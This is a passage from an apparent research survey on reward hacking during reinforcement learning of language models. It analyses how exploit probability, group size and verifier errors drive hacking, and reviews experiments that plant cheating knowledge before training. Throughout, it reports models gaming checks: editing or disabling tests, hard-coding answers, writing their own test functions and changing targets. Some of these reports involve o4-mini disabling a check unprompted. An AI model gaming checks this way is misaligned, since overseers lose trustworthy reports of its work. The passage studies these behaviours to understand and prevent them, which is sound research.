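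The merging task isn't typical of the experiment, though, because its proxy and true reward were negatively correlated. Pan and colleagues found hacking even where the two were strongly positively correlated. A couple of the other failures are open to argument. In the glucose simulator, larger networks gave the patient more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. This counts as a failure because the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, but a patient with good insurance might prefer the larger networks' treatment.

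Pan and colleagues varied what they call optimization power, defined as "the effective search space of policies the agent has access to". They tested three influences on it besides network size. When they let the agent control acceleration more finely in the traffic simulator, the proxy reward stayed roughly level while the true reward fell. Giving the COVID agent better information, through more widespread testing for infection, tended to lower the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had caused no such fall, so a proxy that is safe as one resource grows may be unsafe as another grows.

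The definition resembles the set of policies in Skalse and colleagues' account of hackability, but the word "effective" matters because the small networks could probably represent the exploit even though training didn't lead them to it. Even a very small network can keep a car stationary by braking whatever its input, and the well-behaved network that Pan and colleagues used as a reference for the merging task had a hidden layer of only four units. The experiment doesn't explain why size made the difference.

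None of these networks, large or small, had any pretrained knowledge of traffic, epidemics or reward hacking, so the extra hacking must have come from capability. Capability and knowledge are hard to separate in language models, because a larger model usually also retains more of its training text. If a larger language model hacks a reward that a smaller one did not, it may be better at working out the exploit, or it may recall the exploit from that text.

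### Exploits that a pretrained model may miss

Several of the exploits in this section are things that hardly any person would try, so a stronger searcher, such as a recent language model, won't necessarily find everything that a weaker one finds. According to Lehman and colleagues, even the original developers of Q\*bert, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the million-point bug after decades of play. Some of the Riverraid agents in the 2022 experiment exploited a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the clock ran, so it survived without shooting.

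A pretrained model has learned largely from what people have written and done. In a boat race it will probably head for the finish, because that is what people do in races. It may never circle in a lagoon long enough to discover that circling scores well. OpenAI used similar reasoning in a 2016 post that proposed learning from human demonstrations as a remedy. It argued that most people would try to complete the course, so an agent that imitated them would too. The post reports no experiment that tested this prediction.

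Suppose an environment has two exploits, a test that the agent can edit and a physics bug that it can trigger by twitching in an odd rhythm. The following numbers are invented but reasonable. A blind searcher might trigger the bug once in 10,000 attempts and practically never edit the test. A pretrained model might edit the test once in 1,000 attempts and trigger the bug once in a billion. Over 10,000 attempts, the blind searcher has a 63% chance of finding the bug, and the pretrained model has a chance of about one in 100,000. The pretrained model will almost certainly find the editable test. Each would miss the exploit the other finds, so it makes little sense to call either the stronger searcher.

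Some evidence goes against this. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes an agent called R2D3, which learned partly from demonstrations. Its task was to stack two blocks so that one stayed in contact with a sensor on a wall, as the demonstrators had done. The agent instead learned to press an object against the sensor in a precise way that kept the sensor on after contact ended. Another entry describes an agent that learned the game Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration and found a way to make a key reappear, though this may be an intended feature of the game. Starting from human behaviour evidently doesn't keep an agent away from every bug. It may keep the agent near what people do, so that it finds a faulty sensor on the way to the goal but not a glitch that requires an hour of aimless hopping.

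Agents trained from scratch also differ from one another in ways that don't give a clear ranking. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that their evolutionary agents behaved very differently from agents trained by reinforcement learning, exploiting some games and getting stuck in others. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the evolved agents dived to the bottom and fired left and right until they ran out of oxygen. The researchers also compared two evolutionary algorithms on Q\*bert, using the same network and training time. One found the million-point bug in one run out of three, while the best run of the other averaged 12,775 points. With only three runs each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

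Pretraining also doesn't guarantee that a model will use the exploits it could be expected to know. Some language models hack a coding task the first time they see it. But EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that hacking was harder than expected to produce through reinforcement learning on a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers suspect that their Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one problem to another. That would reflect inclination rather than ability, and the report doesn't compare these models with an optimizer that starts with no prior knowledge.

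A language model that can run code can get around its human habits by writing and running a random search. It could then find the twitch as well as the editable test, if it had a reason to start the search and a simulator fast enough to run millions of attempts.

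## How the starting policy decides which exploits are found and reinforced

An exploit can take over a training run only if the policy produces it at least once and the updates then make it more common. The starting policy affects both steps because it determines how often the exploit appears at first and how many honest solutions appear alongside it.

### Waiting for the first sighting

A run of 200 training steps with 256 rollouts each produces 51,200 rollouts. If the policy writes a particular exploit with a constant probability *p* per rollout, the exploit appears at least once in the run with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^51,200.

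| Probability per rollout | Expected sightings | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 1 in a million | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1 in 10⁴⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁴³ | Practically zero |

The last row of the table is a searcher that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 and has to produce one specific string of ten. When *p* falls by a factor of a hundred, an exploit goes from almost certain to be found to unlikely, and the random searcher's *p* is more than forty orders of magnitude lower still. Making the run ten times longer offsets only a tenfold drop in *p*. When *p* is one in a million, it takes about 693,000 rollouts, or 2,700 steps, to have an even chance of seeing the exploit at least once.

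The calculation ignores how *p* varies across tasks and during training. An average of one in 10,000 could mean that the exploit is fairly common on a few tasks and absent from the rest. *p* also starts to change with the first update. A model that learns to answer without touching the test file becomes less likely to overwrite it. One that learns to run and edit tests may become more likely to overwrite the file, even before it has ever done so. Small values of *p* are also hard to measure, and EleutherAI has been studying whether methods other than plain sampling can estimate them.

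*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* measures the difficulty of this kind of search with a *coverage coefficient*, which compares the starting policy with the best policy that training could reach. The best policy is the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The coefficient is the largest ratio, across all prompts and responses, of a response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the starting policy. If the best policy almost always writes a response that the starting policy writes once in 10,000 attempts, the coefficient is about 10,000. Informally, it is the number of responses one has to draw from the starting policy to get a high reward by chance.

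The main lower bound applies to any algorithm that learns about the model by sampling from it. In the worst case, the algorithm needs roughly as many samples as the coefficient, unless it computes the reward for a large share of all possible responses. The bound is capped because a strong enough penalty keeps even the best policy close to the starting one. The proof uses a case where only one response has a high reward. To find it, an algorithm can search blindly through the model's parameter settings, which takes time exponential in the number of parameters, or keep sampling until the response appears. Better exploration can reduce the number of rewards computed, but not the number of samples.

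The theorem covers a simplified class of models, roughly those in which training adjusts only the last layer, and real training may do better when other rewarded answers lead towards the hidden one. Still, `return True` in the arithmetic puzzle fits the description of a hidden response without partial credit reasonably well. More generally, *Primitives and Paths* (2026), a paper on what post-training can achieve, varied the pretraining data and inferred that one training objective can produce different outcomes depending on what pretraining has made available.

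*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* tests the idea with a target unrelated to cheating. The model earned a reward only if its output contained a fixed line from a film, and rambling reduced the reward. The researchers estimated the probability of the line from 10,000 samples before and after training.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
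| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model did worst because it never wrote the line and so never received the reward. These models differ in more than their starting probabilities, but a comparison within one model supports this explanation. Extra training on the line raised Qwen2-1.5B from 0.31% to 7.96%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 92.5%.

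Partial credit can help the optimizer find an exploit, as it did for the racing boat. Rewarding outputs for being close to the line, measured by the number of single-character edits needed to reach it, brought Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50% instead of 10%. When incomplete versions earn nothing, the starting probability of the complete exploit is a much better guide to whether training will find it.

### What one success is worth

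In the arithmetic puzzle, an exploit got a larger advantage when the other attempts in its group failed. With pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO's advantage formula reduces to

advantage of a pass = √((1 − *s*) ÷ *s*)

where *s* is the share of the group that passes. In a group of 16, an exploit that is the only success has *s* = 1/16 and an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. If eight honest attempts also succeed, nine of the 16 pass and the exploit's advantage drops to 0.88. A model's honest success rate therefore affects how fast it learns to cheat.

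The formula also suggests that sampling more rollouts per task should make hacking appear earlier on tasks that the model can't solve honestly. In a group of 64, a lone success has an advantage of √63, about 7.9, but the update averages over all 64 attempts, so that success contributes about half as much as it would in a group of 16. However, the larger group is about four times as likely to contain a rare exploit, so the expected update toward the exploit roughly doubles.

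*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, the probability of success under GRPO converges to a level above the reference model's. Success means a reward of 1, so if the verifier accepts exploits, some or all of the additional successes may be exploits.

### Planted keywords

A researcher who wants to vary *p* over a wide range can plant an arbitrary exploit and choose how common it is. Prime Intellect, a company that provides tools for reinforcement learning, did this with single words, as Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes. The model had to write short prose, and its reward combined a visible score for the task with a hidden bonus for including a certain word:

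reward = (1 − *w*) × visible score + *w* × hidden bonus

Here *w* is the weight of the hidden bonus. The prompt did not contain the word. Each run trained Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, for 100 steps with 128 rollouts per step.

In the rarity test, the prompt asked only for a story about an ancient forest. Each run rewarded one word, and the chosen words varied in how natural they were in such a story.

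| Hidden word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" reached 47.7% at step 100 and was still climbing. Prime Intellect concludes that no rarity threshold is safe, and that rare hacks are slow but still possible.

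The top half of the table fits exponential growth, in which each halving of the starting share adds a fixed number of steps. From "whisper" to "midnight", each halving adds about three. Below a starting share of 1%, the number rises sharply. Each halving from "midnight" to "copper" adds about twelve steps, and the single halving from "copper" to "Tuesday" adds more than 55.

The batch size is a likely explanation. With 128 rollouts per step, a word that appears in fewer than about 0.8% of rollouts appears less than once per step on average. "Midnight" appeared about twice in a typical step at the start, so training could reinforce it immediately. At its starting rate, "Tuesday" appeared in only 18% of steps, and the other steps provided no information about its reward.

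### Is any exploit too rare?

Prime Intellect is right in the sense that any exploit with a probability above zero will appear if the run is long enough, but these experiments hardly test whether it would appear in a run of practical length. At 128 rollouts per step, a run of 100 steps has 12,800 rollouts, so even "Tuesday" should appear about 20 times at its starting rate. An exploit with a probability of one in a million would have a 1.3% chance of appearing in such a run. Extending the three-to-five-step rule that Prime Intellect gives for common words would put that exploit at 50% within about 90 steps, but it would take about 7,800 steps on average just to appear once.

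The estimate for "Tuesday" is also uncertain. All six shares in the table match whole-number counts out of 640 stories, which would make 0.16% a single story. One story in 640 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.9%, a range that includes the shares for "copper" and "ocean". The table gives only one result per word, although repeating a run would have cost less than a dollar, according to Prime Intellect.

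The forest prompt also favored the hidden word. The prompt had no formal constraints to satisfy, so training presumably had little else to improve.

The slow rise of "Tuesday" may partly reflect how much of the story had to change. A story can mention Tuesday in any sentence and still be good, but rewarding the word raised the share of stories with "iron" by 20 percentage points and made words such as "crystal" and "lantern" less common, apparently because the model switched from fairy tales to more concrete adventures. Rewarding "copper" changed almost nothing else, since a copper key fits easily into a story set in a forest.

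Real exploits often take several coordinated steps. EleutherAI built a set of coding problems whose exploits range from inserting a particular string as a comment to altering the inputs from which the verifier computes its expected answers. The problem descriptions contained hints from which a model could in principle work out the exploit. Even so, in an example run with Qwen 3 models, EleutherAI's measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and some of the measure's rise came from honest programs with bugs that the tests missed.

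Before training, Qwen2-1.5B wrote the film line 0.31% of the time, and the same share of another model's stories contained "copper". "Copper" reached half the stories in 45 steps, while the film line ended at 0.71%. The two experiments used different models and training settings, so the difference can't be attributed to the length of the target alone. But a starting probability of 0.31% evidently doesn't determine the outcome.

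### When the task leaves nothing else to learn

In its second set of runs, Prime Intellect used "silver" as the hidden word throughout and changed how the visible task was scored. The prompt asked for prose that met a list of checkable requirements, such as using no commas, writing exactly five sentences and starting each sentence with a different letter.

| Rule for the visible score | Visible score during training | Steps until the hidden word reached 50% |
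|---|---|---|
| Every check must pass | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hidden word spread fastest when the visible task was impossible, next fastest when it was trivial, and slowest when the model could gradually improve at it. Prime Intellect attributes this to the two parts of the reward competing for a limited training signal.

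GRPO's normalisation would produce the same pattern. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 contains "silver". If all 16 have the same visible score, whether 0 or 1, the hidden bonus is the only difference in their rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives that answer an advantage of 3.9, however small the bonus is. If the visible scores vary too, they increase the standard deviation, so the same bonus adds less to the advantage.

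An attempt to block the exploit backfired for a similar reason. Prime Intellect added a rule against words containing the letter *v*, which the hidden word "silver" breaks. The rule made the visible task harder, so its score levelled off sooner and "silver" spread more readily. A system message telling the model not to write about metals also made it hack earlier, at step 41 instead of step 64, perhaps because naming metals made "silver" more likely. A 3B version of the model hacked at step 53 instead of step 66.

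These experiments are also small and have no reported repeats, so the four-step difference between two kinds of trivial task probably isn't meaningful. The large gap between impossible and learnable tasks is more convincing, partly because it matches the arithmetic.

Prime Intellect also reports that the variance of the hidden reward peaks within two steps of the moment when half the answers contain the word. This is not very informative, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is always largest at one half.

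### Predicting the onset

In *SimHack*, Deng and colleagues recorded a much larger set of experiments, with 325 training runs and more than 19 million rollouts. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on programming problems with one of two loopholes. In most runs, the prompt said that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, but did not show the function. A model could earn full reward by writing its own version and passing it. In the other runs, a program needed to pass only the examples printed in the problem to earn full reward, so the model could hard-code their answers.

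Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher initial hack rate can take substantially longer than one with a lower rate to reach the onset, the first step at which half the rollouts hack. Runs with the same starting policy also differed widely. Increasing the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 32 or 64 could make the onset earlier, in line with the group-size calculation. Ordering the problems from easy to hard also led to earlier hacking than many other orders. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, where few honest solutions compete with an exploit the model has already found.

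The most common way of passing a weak test at first need not become the most common later. Among the programs that passed only the printed examples, ordinary wrong solutions were fairly common at first and blatant hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated.

Deng and colleagues built a simulator that predicts the onset without carrying out the run. For each problem, it keeps three probabilities, for a correct solution, a hack and anything else. At each step it draws imaginary rollouts from these probabilities, computes their advantages within each group and updates the probabilities. It stores the accumulated effect of training as an offset Δ to the log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the probability of a hack (or a correct solution) divided by the probability of "anything else". Leaving out some smoothing over recent steps, the update is

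new Δ = Δ + ρ × (*A* × Δ + *b*)

where ρ follows the learning rate, and *A* and *b* depend on the rollouts just drawn. *A* strengthens or weakens the drift that has already built up, and *b* adds new drift. Both include learned effects between problems, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on hundreds of others.

The starting policy affects how much training it takes for a hack to become common. Suppose a model hacks 1% of the time. If training adds 3 to the log-odds of hacking, the hack rate rises to 17%, and if it adds 5, the rate reaches 60%. A model that starts with a hack rate of 0.01% reaches only about 1.5% when training adds 5. To reach 60%, it needs about another 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. Training can therefore close a hundredfold gap in the starting hack rate *p* quickly if *b*, the amount it adds to the log-odds, is large, but it never closes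 the gap if *b* is zero or negative.

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6B model, then used it to predict the median onset of hacking in eight different training set-ups with the 4B model, each of which had ten real runs for comparison. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average. Using the median of five real runs to predict the median of the other five from the same set-up gave an average error of 23.5%. Runs of the same set-up evidently vary a great deal, so a single run is a poor measure of how soon a reward will be hacked.

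The 11.3% average error makes the simulator look slightly more accurate than it is, because one of the eight set-ups, with a lower learning rate, has an error of exactly zero for both the simulator and the real runs. Deng and colleagues count the last training step as the onset when hacking never reaches one half, so it probably never did in either the real or the simulated runs of this set-up. The other seven set-ups have an average error of 12.9%, still well below the 26.9% for the real runs.

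The simulator can also help choose an order for the problems that delays hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with four orders selected using the simulator than with four standard orders, with the same problems and the same loophole. But the simulator has to learn from runs in the same environment where the exploit has already spread. A developer can use it to predict when a known kind of hacking will take over, but not whether a model will discover a kind that never appeared in those runs.

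### What the exploit competes with

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies what it calls the hacked share, *q*, which is the fraction of verifier-accepted answers that are exploits rather than correct. If a model passes 80% of the time and half of those passes are exploits, *q* is 0.5 and the model is right only 40% of the time.

Their analysis treats training as a smooth movement in the direction that raises the reward fastest. The hacked share grows whenever

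leakage + *q* × *D* > 0

*D* measures how differently the model's parameters would have to change to favour exploits and to favour correct answers. It is never negative, and its contribution grows with *q* because exploits that are already common contribute more to the update. *Leakage* is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct answers, and negative when learning the task properly works against the exploit. If leakage is negative, exploits gain ground only when their share of accepted answers exceeds a threshold. With a leakage of −0.2 and a *D* of 1, that threshold is 20%. It moves during training as leakage and *D* change.

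Moya and colleagues tested how the starting mixture of answers affected training, using small artificial problems where they could set the mixture exactly. In every case, the verifier accepted two-thirds of the policy's initial answers. When half of these accepted answers were exploits, correctness fell throughout the recorded period. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 10% it kept improving. The verifier's reward rose in all three cases, so monitoring the reward alone would not have revealed the declines in correctness.

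They also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table. The verifier checked only the last pair of the twelve-digit answer. Each prompt contained a hint with a correct last pair and a wrong beginning, so the model could exploit the verifier by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on one of two mixtures. One had 40% correct answers, 40% copied hints and 20% rejected answers, and the other had 30%, 30% and 40%.

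| Rejected answers in the mixture | Accepted, before → after | Correct, before → after | Hacked share, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.5% → 98.8% | 31.2% → 0.5% | 61.2% → 99.5% |
| 40% | 69.5% → 99.4% | 30.5% → 2.2% | 56.2% → 97.8% |

The change took only 320 sampled answers per run. But comparing the two mixtures reveals little about the effect of *p*, because both contained equal numbers of correct answers and exploits, and exploits made up most of both models' accepted answers at the start. Moya and colleagues add that changing the mixture also changes how the model responds to later updates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting proportions. The artificial problems provide better evidence of that effect.

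It also matters whether an exploit works on other tasks. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) trained a tiny network on the 64 products from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. The verifier always accepted the right answer and exactly one wrong answer to each problem, but the number of problems that shared the same wrong answer varied. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers. Under GRPO, that share fell by about 10 percentage points when each problem had its own wrong answer, and rose by about 66 points when all 64 shared one.

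This happens because the problems share the network's parameters. A wrong answer that only one problem accepts fails on the other 63. Each time the network gives that answer on one of those 63, the update makes it less likely there and somewhat less likely on the problem that accepts it. An answer that every problem accepts is never penalized this way. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that accepted the wrong answer no longer mattered.

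In a simplified version of the analysis, a wrong answer spreads when the share of its probability on problems that accept it exceeds the overall pass rate. Suppose the network writes "77" equally often on every problem, and 16 of the 64 problems accept it. That share is 25%, so "77" should become more common when the pass rate is 10% and less common when it is 50%. The rule ignores other effects about as large, and the learning rate also matters. With one common training algorithm, even wrong answers accepted by only one problem spread at the two highest learning rates.

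This may help explain why researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning amplifies hacking. In the arithmetic puzzle, `return True` works on every problem, and Khalifa and colleagues saw reinforcement learning amplify such edits. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), by contrast, the exploits are buggy programs that happen to pass the few tests for one task. Zhang trained a 1.5B coding model for 400 steps on 250 Python tasks, using either about three original tests per task or about a hundred generated ones. With the original tests, wrong programs that passed were as common in the first steps as later. Untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, and training on the weaker tests lowered accuracy on new tasks by at most 0.75 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

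Li and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, and it doesn't fully fit Zhang's results. If it were correct, we would expect errors that work on a single task to decline, but Zhang found that they declined in only one of three model families and stayed flat in the other two.

### What the starting probability settles

An exploit's starting probability, *p*, is most useful for ruling that exploit out. If *p* multiplied by the number of rollouts is far below one, the run will probably never sample the exploit, unless training on other answers raises *p*. This calculation covers only one exploit at a time, and many rare exploits can add up. A model that could write a thousand different exploits, each with a probability of one in a million, would hack about once in a thousand rollouts, or about 51 times in the run of 51,200. A developer who has measured only the exploits on a list may therefore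 greatly underestimate how often the model will hack.

A large *p* is weaker evidence. It means that training will find the exploit and starts closer to a hack rate of one half. But the buggy programs in Zhang's experiment were common from the start and never took over, while hard-coding took over in the SimHack runs despite being rare at first. Predicting the outcome also requires knowing how often the model solves the tasks honestly and how many of them the same exploit works on. Both depend on the model and the set of tasks, so a new starting policy can change the outcome even if its *p* is the same.

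## Experiments that add exploit knowledge before training

The most direct test of whether prior knowledge makes a reward easier to hack is to keep the reward fixed and change what the model knows. Researchers train one copy of a model on descriptions or demonstrations of cheating, leave another copy as it is, and then put both through the same reinforcement learning. If only the first copy learns to hack, the difference can't come from the reward.

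No study matches this design perfectly. Extra training also changes how well a model solves the tasks honestly, and some of the experiments lack the comparison run that would settle the question. Two of the experiments mainly tested whether a model that learns to hack rewards then misbehaves in unrelated ways, so their evidence about prior knowledge is partly a by-product.

### A few cheats among thousands of examples

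Khalifa and colleagues trained eight publicly available Qwen and Llama models, each with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, on the puzzle with the editable test. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six improved at the puzzles, although they could have edited the files just as easily.

The researchers then added a stage of supervised finetuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model, which attempted about 16,000 puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 answers that passed the test. Developers often filter data this way, but the filter also keeps any cheat that works. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it occasionally disabled the check without being asked to. About 1.2% of the remaining examples, roughly 190, were cheats.

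After finetuning, the models still hacked at a rate close to zero when reinforcement learning began, but those that learned to hack did so within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not hacked before, reached peak rates of 80% to 90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Of the four 7B and 8B models, only Llama 3.1 8B never started hacking, although it was finetuned on the same examples. Two of the smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20%.

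Training can reinforce cheating even when the starting hack rate is near zero. Each step had 256 rollouts, so a hack rate of 0.5%, which would be hard to see on a graph, would still produce about one cheat per step.

Comparing the models with and without finetuning doesn't isolate the effect of the cheats, because the roughly 15,400 honest examples changed the models too. Khalifa and colleagues therefore ran a better control on Qwen2.5-7B, in which they removed every cheat from the examples, repeated the finetuning and ran the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero for the whole run, and the model ended up solving about 78% of the puzzles honestly.

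About 190 of 15,599 examples made the difference between a run with almost no cheating and one in which the model cheated nearly every time. The reward, files and training method were the same in both runs. This is probably the cleanest causal evidence that prior training can determine whether a model hacks a given reward, but it comes from one model, and Khalifa and colleagues report no repeated runs.

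### The share of cheats

The smaller models may have resisted only because they saw too few cheats. To test this, Khalifa and colleagues built finetuning sets of 2,000 examples for three 3B models and replaced honest answers with cheats until cheats made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the set. The table gives the approximate hack rate each model eventually reached in reinforcement learning.

| Model | No finetuning | 5% cheats | 10% or 20% cheats |
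|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Did not learn to hack | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Did not learn to hack | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60% | 19% | 45–52% |

In all three models, the rapid rise in hacking started later with 5% cheats than with 10% or 20%. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share of cheats affected only how soon the model reached its final hacking rate.

In the last row, Qwen2.5-3B unexpectedly cheated less after finetuning on a set with 5% cheats (about 19% of the time) than after reinforcement learning alone (about 60%). The comparison is rough because the 19% comes from a training curve and the 60% from a final evaluation, but the gap is large. A plausible reason is that the other 95% of the examples taught the model to solve more of the puzzles honestly, so it more often had another way to earn the reward. If so, finetuning that shows a model how to cheat can still reduce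 how often it cheats.

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share of cheats matters, and contrast this with earlier work on poisoned training data, which found that a roughly fixed number of bad examples is enough however large the dataset. But their test kept the dataset the same size, so the number and share of cheats rose together, from 100 (5%) to 400 (20%), and the test can't separate their effects. Comparing it with the first experiment helps a little. Llama 3.2 3B's hacking rate stayed below 20% with about 190 cheats among 15,599 examples, but reached about 80% with 100 cheats among 2,000 examples. More hacking from fewer cheats suggests that the share matters, or that thousands of additional honest examples protect a model.

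This also makes the resistance of Llama 3.1 8B harder to interpret. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that its pretraining or later training may differ in some relevant way. The smaller Llama model did not resist at 5%, but they tried the higher shares only on 3B models, so nobody knows whether the 8B model would have resisted at that share.

### The examples also influenced which exploit appeared

Khalifa and colleagues also counted how often two of the models that hacked disabled the check, and how often they changed the target.

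| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Finetuning with 1.2% cheats, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning alone |
| Hack rate | 96.3% | 60.7% |
| Share of hacks that changed the test file | 100% | 0% |
| Share of hacks that changed the target | 0% | 100% |

The model that had imitated o4-mini's cheats always tampered with the test, while the model that had seen none always changed the target. A sample answer from the second model suggests how it found this exploit. Asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it tried a few sums, decided that the puzzle might contain an error, settled on an expression worth 175 and wrote 175 in place of the target. This is close to an honest attempt that goes wrong at the last step, so a model with no particular experience of cheating could easily find it by accident. Disabling a checking function is more deliberate, and o4-mini's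 examples demonstrated it.

The two models differ in size as well as training, which weakens the comparison. Qwen2.5-7B did not hack at all without the finetuning, so it has no earlier exploit to compare. Still, the two models' exploits were very different, and making the test file read-only would have stopped only the 7B model's. Engineers who ran only the 3B model would have learned to protect the target and might have left the test file open.

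The figures above come from always choosing the most probable next token. When Khalifa and colleagues instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the 7B model's hack rate fell to 85%, while the 3B model's stayed at about 60%. They interpret this as a sign that finetuning followed by reinforcement learning had concentrated the 7B model's probability on one stereotyped answer.

### Planting descriptions instead of demonstrations

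The examples from o4-mini showed complete cheats on the same puzzle that the models were later given. Most of the text about cheating that a language model is trained on only describes exploits, in articles, forum posts and papers, so the model would have to turn a description into an action.

In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute published *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which tested whether descriptions are enough. They were using open models to replicate an experiment that Anthropic had run on its own models. They used the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3, whose developers publish the training data and intermediate versions, and the 20B and 120B versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

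They planted the knowledge by *synthetic document finetuning*, further training on generated text that resembles ordinary pretraining data. About 70,000 made-up news articles, research papers and blog posts described three ways to pass a programming test without solving the problem. One makes every comparison succeed, another ends the program before the checks run, and the third changes the result that the testing software records. The models trained on these documents for two passes, then received brief ordinary instruction training, followed by reinforcement learning on hard programming problems where all three exploits worked.

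Training on the documents taught the models about the exploits. When asked general questions about reward hacking, models trained on the documents mentioned one of the three exploits 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for models that weren't. The effect on behaviour was much smaller. Before reinforcement learning, and with nothing about exploits in the prompt, the models trained on the documents used the exploits very rarely, and the original models never did.

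Golechha and colleagues also ran models with hints, meaning the models were told in the prompt about the exploits and asked not to use them. Because of a configuration mistake, another set of runs had both documents and hints. Reinforcement learning had the following outcomes.

| What the model had | Olmo 7B and 32B | GPT-OSS 20B and 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Learned to hack | Did not learn to hack |
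| Hints only | Learned to hack in most runs | Learned to hack in most runs |
| Documents and hints | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |
| Neither, with the exploits open | No run reported | No run reported |

The exceptions in the second row depend on the strength of the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting policy. Without that penalty, Olmo 7B learned from documents but not from hints, so a hint in the prompt isn't always the more effective way to supply an exploit.

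Text that only described exploits was enough for the Olmo models to find and reinforce them during training, but only after Golechha and colleagues changed the original training settings. In the runs with documents only, they used larger groups of rollouts than in the runs with hints, and relaxed a limit on how far a single update can raise the probability of a token. Both changes make it easier for a rare behaviour to appear and spread.

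### The missing comparison

The empty row in the table is a serious gap. Golechha and colleagues have a baseline without hacking, but they produced it by closing the exploits. That baseline suits their main question, whether learning to hack makes a model misbehave elsewhere. It can't show what the documents contributed, because a model can't learn to use exploits that don't work, whatever it has read.

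Showing that the documents caused the hacking would require training an Olmo model with the exploits open and the same generous exploration settings, but without documents or hints. If that model also learned to hack, the documents may have only sped up the hacking, or had no effect. This outcome is plausible, because two of the eight models in the puzzle experiment learned to cheat with no preparation beyond their ordinary training.

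The nearest substitute is the test before reinforcement learning, in which the original models never used an exploit. This makes it likely that the documents helped, but it doesn't rule out that the original models would have found exploits during training without them. A model that produces no exploit in 1,000 attempts could still have a true rate as high as 0.3%, and an exploit that common would appear many times in a normal run.

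In these runs, whether a model learned to hack depended on how it got its knowledge of the exploits. The GPT-OSS models learned to hack when the prompt described the exploits, but not when they had only seen descriptions of them beforehand. Knowing that a model "knows" an exploit therefore isn't enough to predict whether it will learn to hack. The model may recall the exploit when reward hacking is mentioned but never recall it while working on a programming problem.

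### Inclination without instruction

Hu and colleagues planted documents to make a model more or less inclined to cheat, without teaching it how. They used an earlier Claude model to write two collections. In one, Claude hacks rewards whenever it can, and hacking is the most efficient way to maximize reward. In the other, Claude never hacks, and following the user's intent is the most efficient way to maximize reward.

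The two collections use words related to reward hacking about equally often, so reading about the subject can't by itself explain a difference between the models. They differ mainly in what they claim Claude does. The collection that describes Claude as a reward hacker was larger, at about 150 million tokens against 92 million, but most of the effect appeared within the first 59 million tokens, so the extra text probably mattered little.

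Hu and colleagues trained several pretrained models of different sizes on each collection and gave them tasks that encourage shortcuts, such as writing a persuasive review of a mediocre phone. Another model judged whether each answer gamed the request, for example by ignoring known faults.

| Model | No documents | Claude always hacks | Claude never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
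| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

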